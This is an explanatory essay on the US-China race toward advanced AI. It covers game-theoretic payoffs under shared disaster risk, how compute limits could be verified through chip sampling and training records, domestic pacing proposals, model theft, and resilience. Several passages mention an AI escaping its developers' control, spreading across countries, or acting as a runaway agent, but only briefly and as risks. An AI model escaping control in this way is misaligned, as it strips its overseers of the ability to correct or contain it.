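In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study when the United States and China could cooperate. In Root's simplest game, both economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repetition often helps players cooperate, because each can punish cheating in the next round. It could fail to help here if, for example, one country cheated and won so decisively that there was no next round.

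Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. An example with invented numbers shows how a shared risk can make cooperation possible.

Suppose the country that dominates AI gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 50 each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and spends 10 on the effort, which leaves 40 on average. A disaster, such as an AI that escapes control, is worth −100 to each.

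| What happens | Value to you without a risk of disaster | Risk of disaster | Value to you with that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 100 | 30% | 40 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | 30% | −30 |
| Both race | 40 | 40% | −16 |

Without the risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, since 100 beats 50 and 40 beats 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 40, although both would have preferred 50.

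When the risk is included, a government does best by matching its rival. Holding back yields 50 rather than 40 if the rival also holds back, and racing yields −16 rather than −30 if the rival races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. On these figures, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 58 percent likely to do the same.

The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Suppose Chinese leaders accept the risks in the table, but American leaders think the chance of disaster is only 10 percent if one country races and 20 percent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 80 to the United States, and racing together is worth 12. Racing is again the better choice for the United States whatever China does, and Chinese leaders who know this will race too. The deal can fail because just one government is confident, and this may be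 the best reason for the two countries to compare test results.

Inspections could still make the agreement work. If China detects American cheating early enough to start a race of its own, the United States gets a payoff of 12 instead of 80. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early detection passes 44 percent, far below the 99 percent that the Joint Chiefs thought inadequate in 1946, when a country might have built bombs before anyone could respond. Imperfect inspections could be enough for an AI agreement only if the honest side kept the means to catch up.

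### What inspectors could count

Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide and slow to build. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H200s draw about 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips are doing.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit AI training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would examine some of the chips and check that the saved weights matched the records. Governments would also track sales of new chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

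Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they miss every chip used for the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. But this works only for chips on the register, which would not include smuggled ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance that could back one another up. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of this technology.

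Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Suppose two countries cap the compute in any training run, and researchers learn to train models three times as efficiently each year. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect. AI companies could also shift their effort to areas the cap didn't cover, as navies did with cruisers after 1922, by improving their algorithms or giving finished models more computing time.

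Civilian uses can also make a technology harder to limit. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and letting them see more gives away more secrets when the technology is widely used. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

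Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would pass this test, because it would look different from civilian AI and stand apart from the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but in the present race the same model can write an online shop's software and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. The companies that build the most capable models also sell access to them, and would have to show their training methods to inspectors, who might pass those methods to competitors. The Joint Chiefs raised a similar objection about American factories in 1946.

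Even with perfect inspections, governments would have to agree on a ratio. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States had about five times China's share of the computing power Epoch could count. A cap that froze those shares would hold China to a 5:1 ratio, which is more unequal than the 5:3 naval ratio that Japanese officers resented. An equal cap would require the United States to give up most of its lead. Britain did so in the 1922 naval treaty, but to the United States, which it neither feared nor could outbuild.

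Other countries would also object to a freeze. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of its founders, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology, as Roytburg reported.

### Slowing down at home

Some of the pressure for limits comes from within AI companies. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that governments should start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they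 should then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system, though Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts.

Amodei proposed rules for American companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The rules would include outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

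David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. His suspicion is reasonable, since Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could meet such rules most easily. But the rules could still make AI safer, even if they favor those companies.

The other common objection is that slowing down would help China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The objection has some force. If only American companies waited 90 days, a single wait could use up the three-month gap that Raschka measured.

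A short wait might not erase the American lead, because that gap leaves out unreleased American models, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down too. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own range of AI chips. A short wait therefore looks acceptable, but many repeated waits would be hard to defend unless China also waited.

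In 1912 Churchill offered to slow British warship building if Germany slowed its own, and German officials could check his promise by counting British ships. Beijing would find it much harder to tell whether an American company was using its newest model for research, so even a sincere American slowdown might not persuade China to follow.

### Copying, allies and resilience

If a government can neither stop a rival nor reach a deal with it, it may still be able to copy what the rival builds. CNAS wants Washington to be ready to do this, and also advises it to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. Stalin copied the American plutonium bomb using Klaus Fuchs's description, which was useful only because Soviet factories could produce plutonium. A stolen AI model likewise needs chips to run on, so the United States, which has more of them, could do more with a Chinese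 model than China could do with an American one.

The prospect of copying can also reduce the motive for war. In the earlier example of Powell's condition, war became worthwhile once the odds shifted suddenly by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would shift the odds by 40 points if nobody could copy it, but by only 20 if the other side could do so within months. War would then be worthwhile only if nobody could copy the breakthrough. The leader will try to prevent theft, and better security would bring back the larger shift.

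Theft and inspection also interfere with each other. A country planning to steal a rival's model would gladly send inspectors into the rival's laboratories, so the rival, like Stalin in 1946, would have reason to refuse them.

Countries that cannot build leading models may look for a protector that can. But a protector with overwhelming power might lose interest in them, the same problem that troubled South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. This time both have something to bargain with, because AI developers everywhere need the memory and processors their companies make. CNAS recommends that Washington offer other countries AI compatible with democracy and avoid limiting their choices more than necessary. Beijing is making a rival offer through its new organisation.

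Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, which doesn't depend on who wins the race or on anyone keeping a promise. They model it on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they want American leaders to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's turn to cheap countermeasures against Reagan's missile shield. For AI, resilience might mean keeping nuclear command systems off outside networks, fixing software vulnerabilities before an enemy finds them, and spreading data centres over more sites.

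Soviet engineers knew what they had to defeat because American officials described the shield in public, and they had time to prepare because it was decades away. Defenders against a rival's AI would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has designed, possibly with only months of warning. Resilience would also do much less about an AI that escaped its developers' control and spread to other countries. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported in September that Bessent wanted the two governments to reach a common view of such risks, including runaway AI agents. The incident channel is meant to carry warnings about them.
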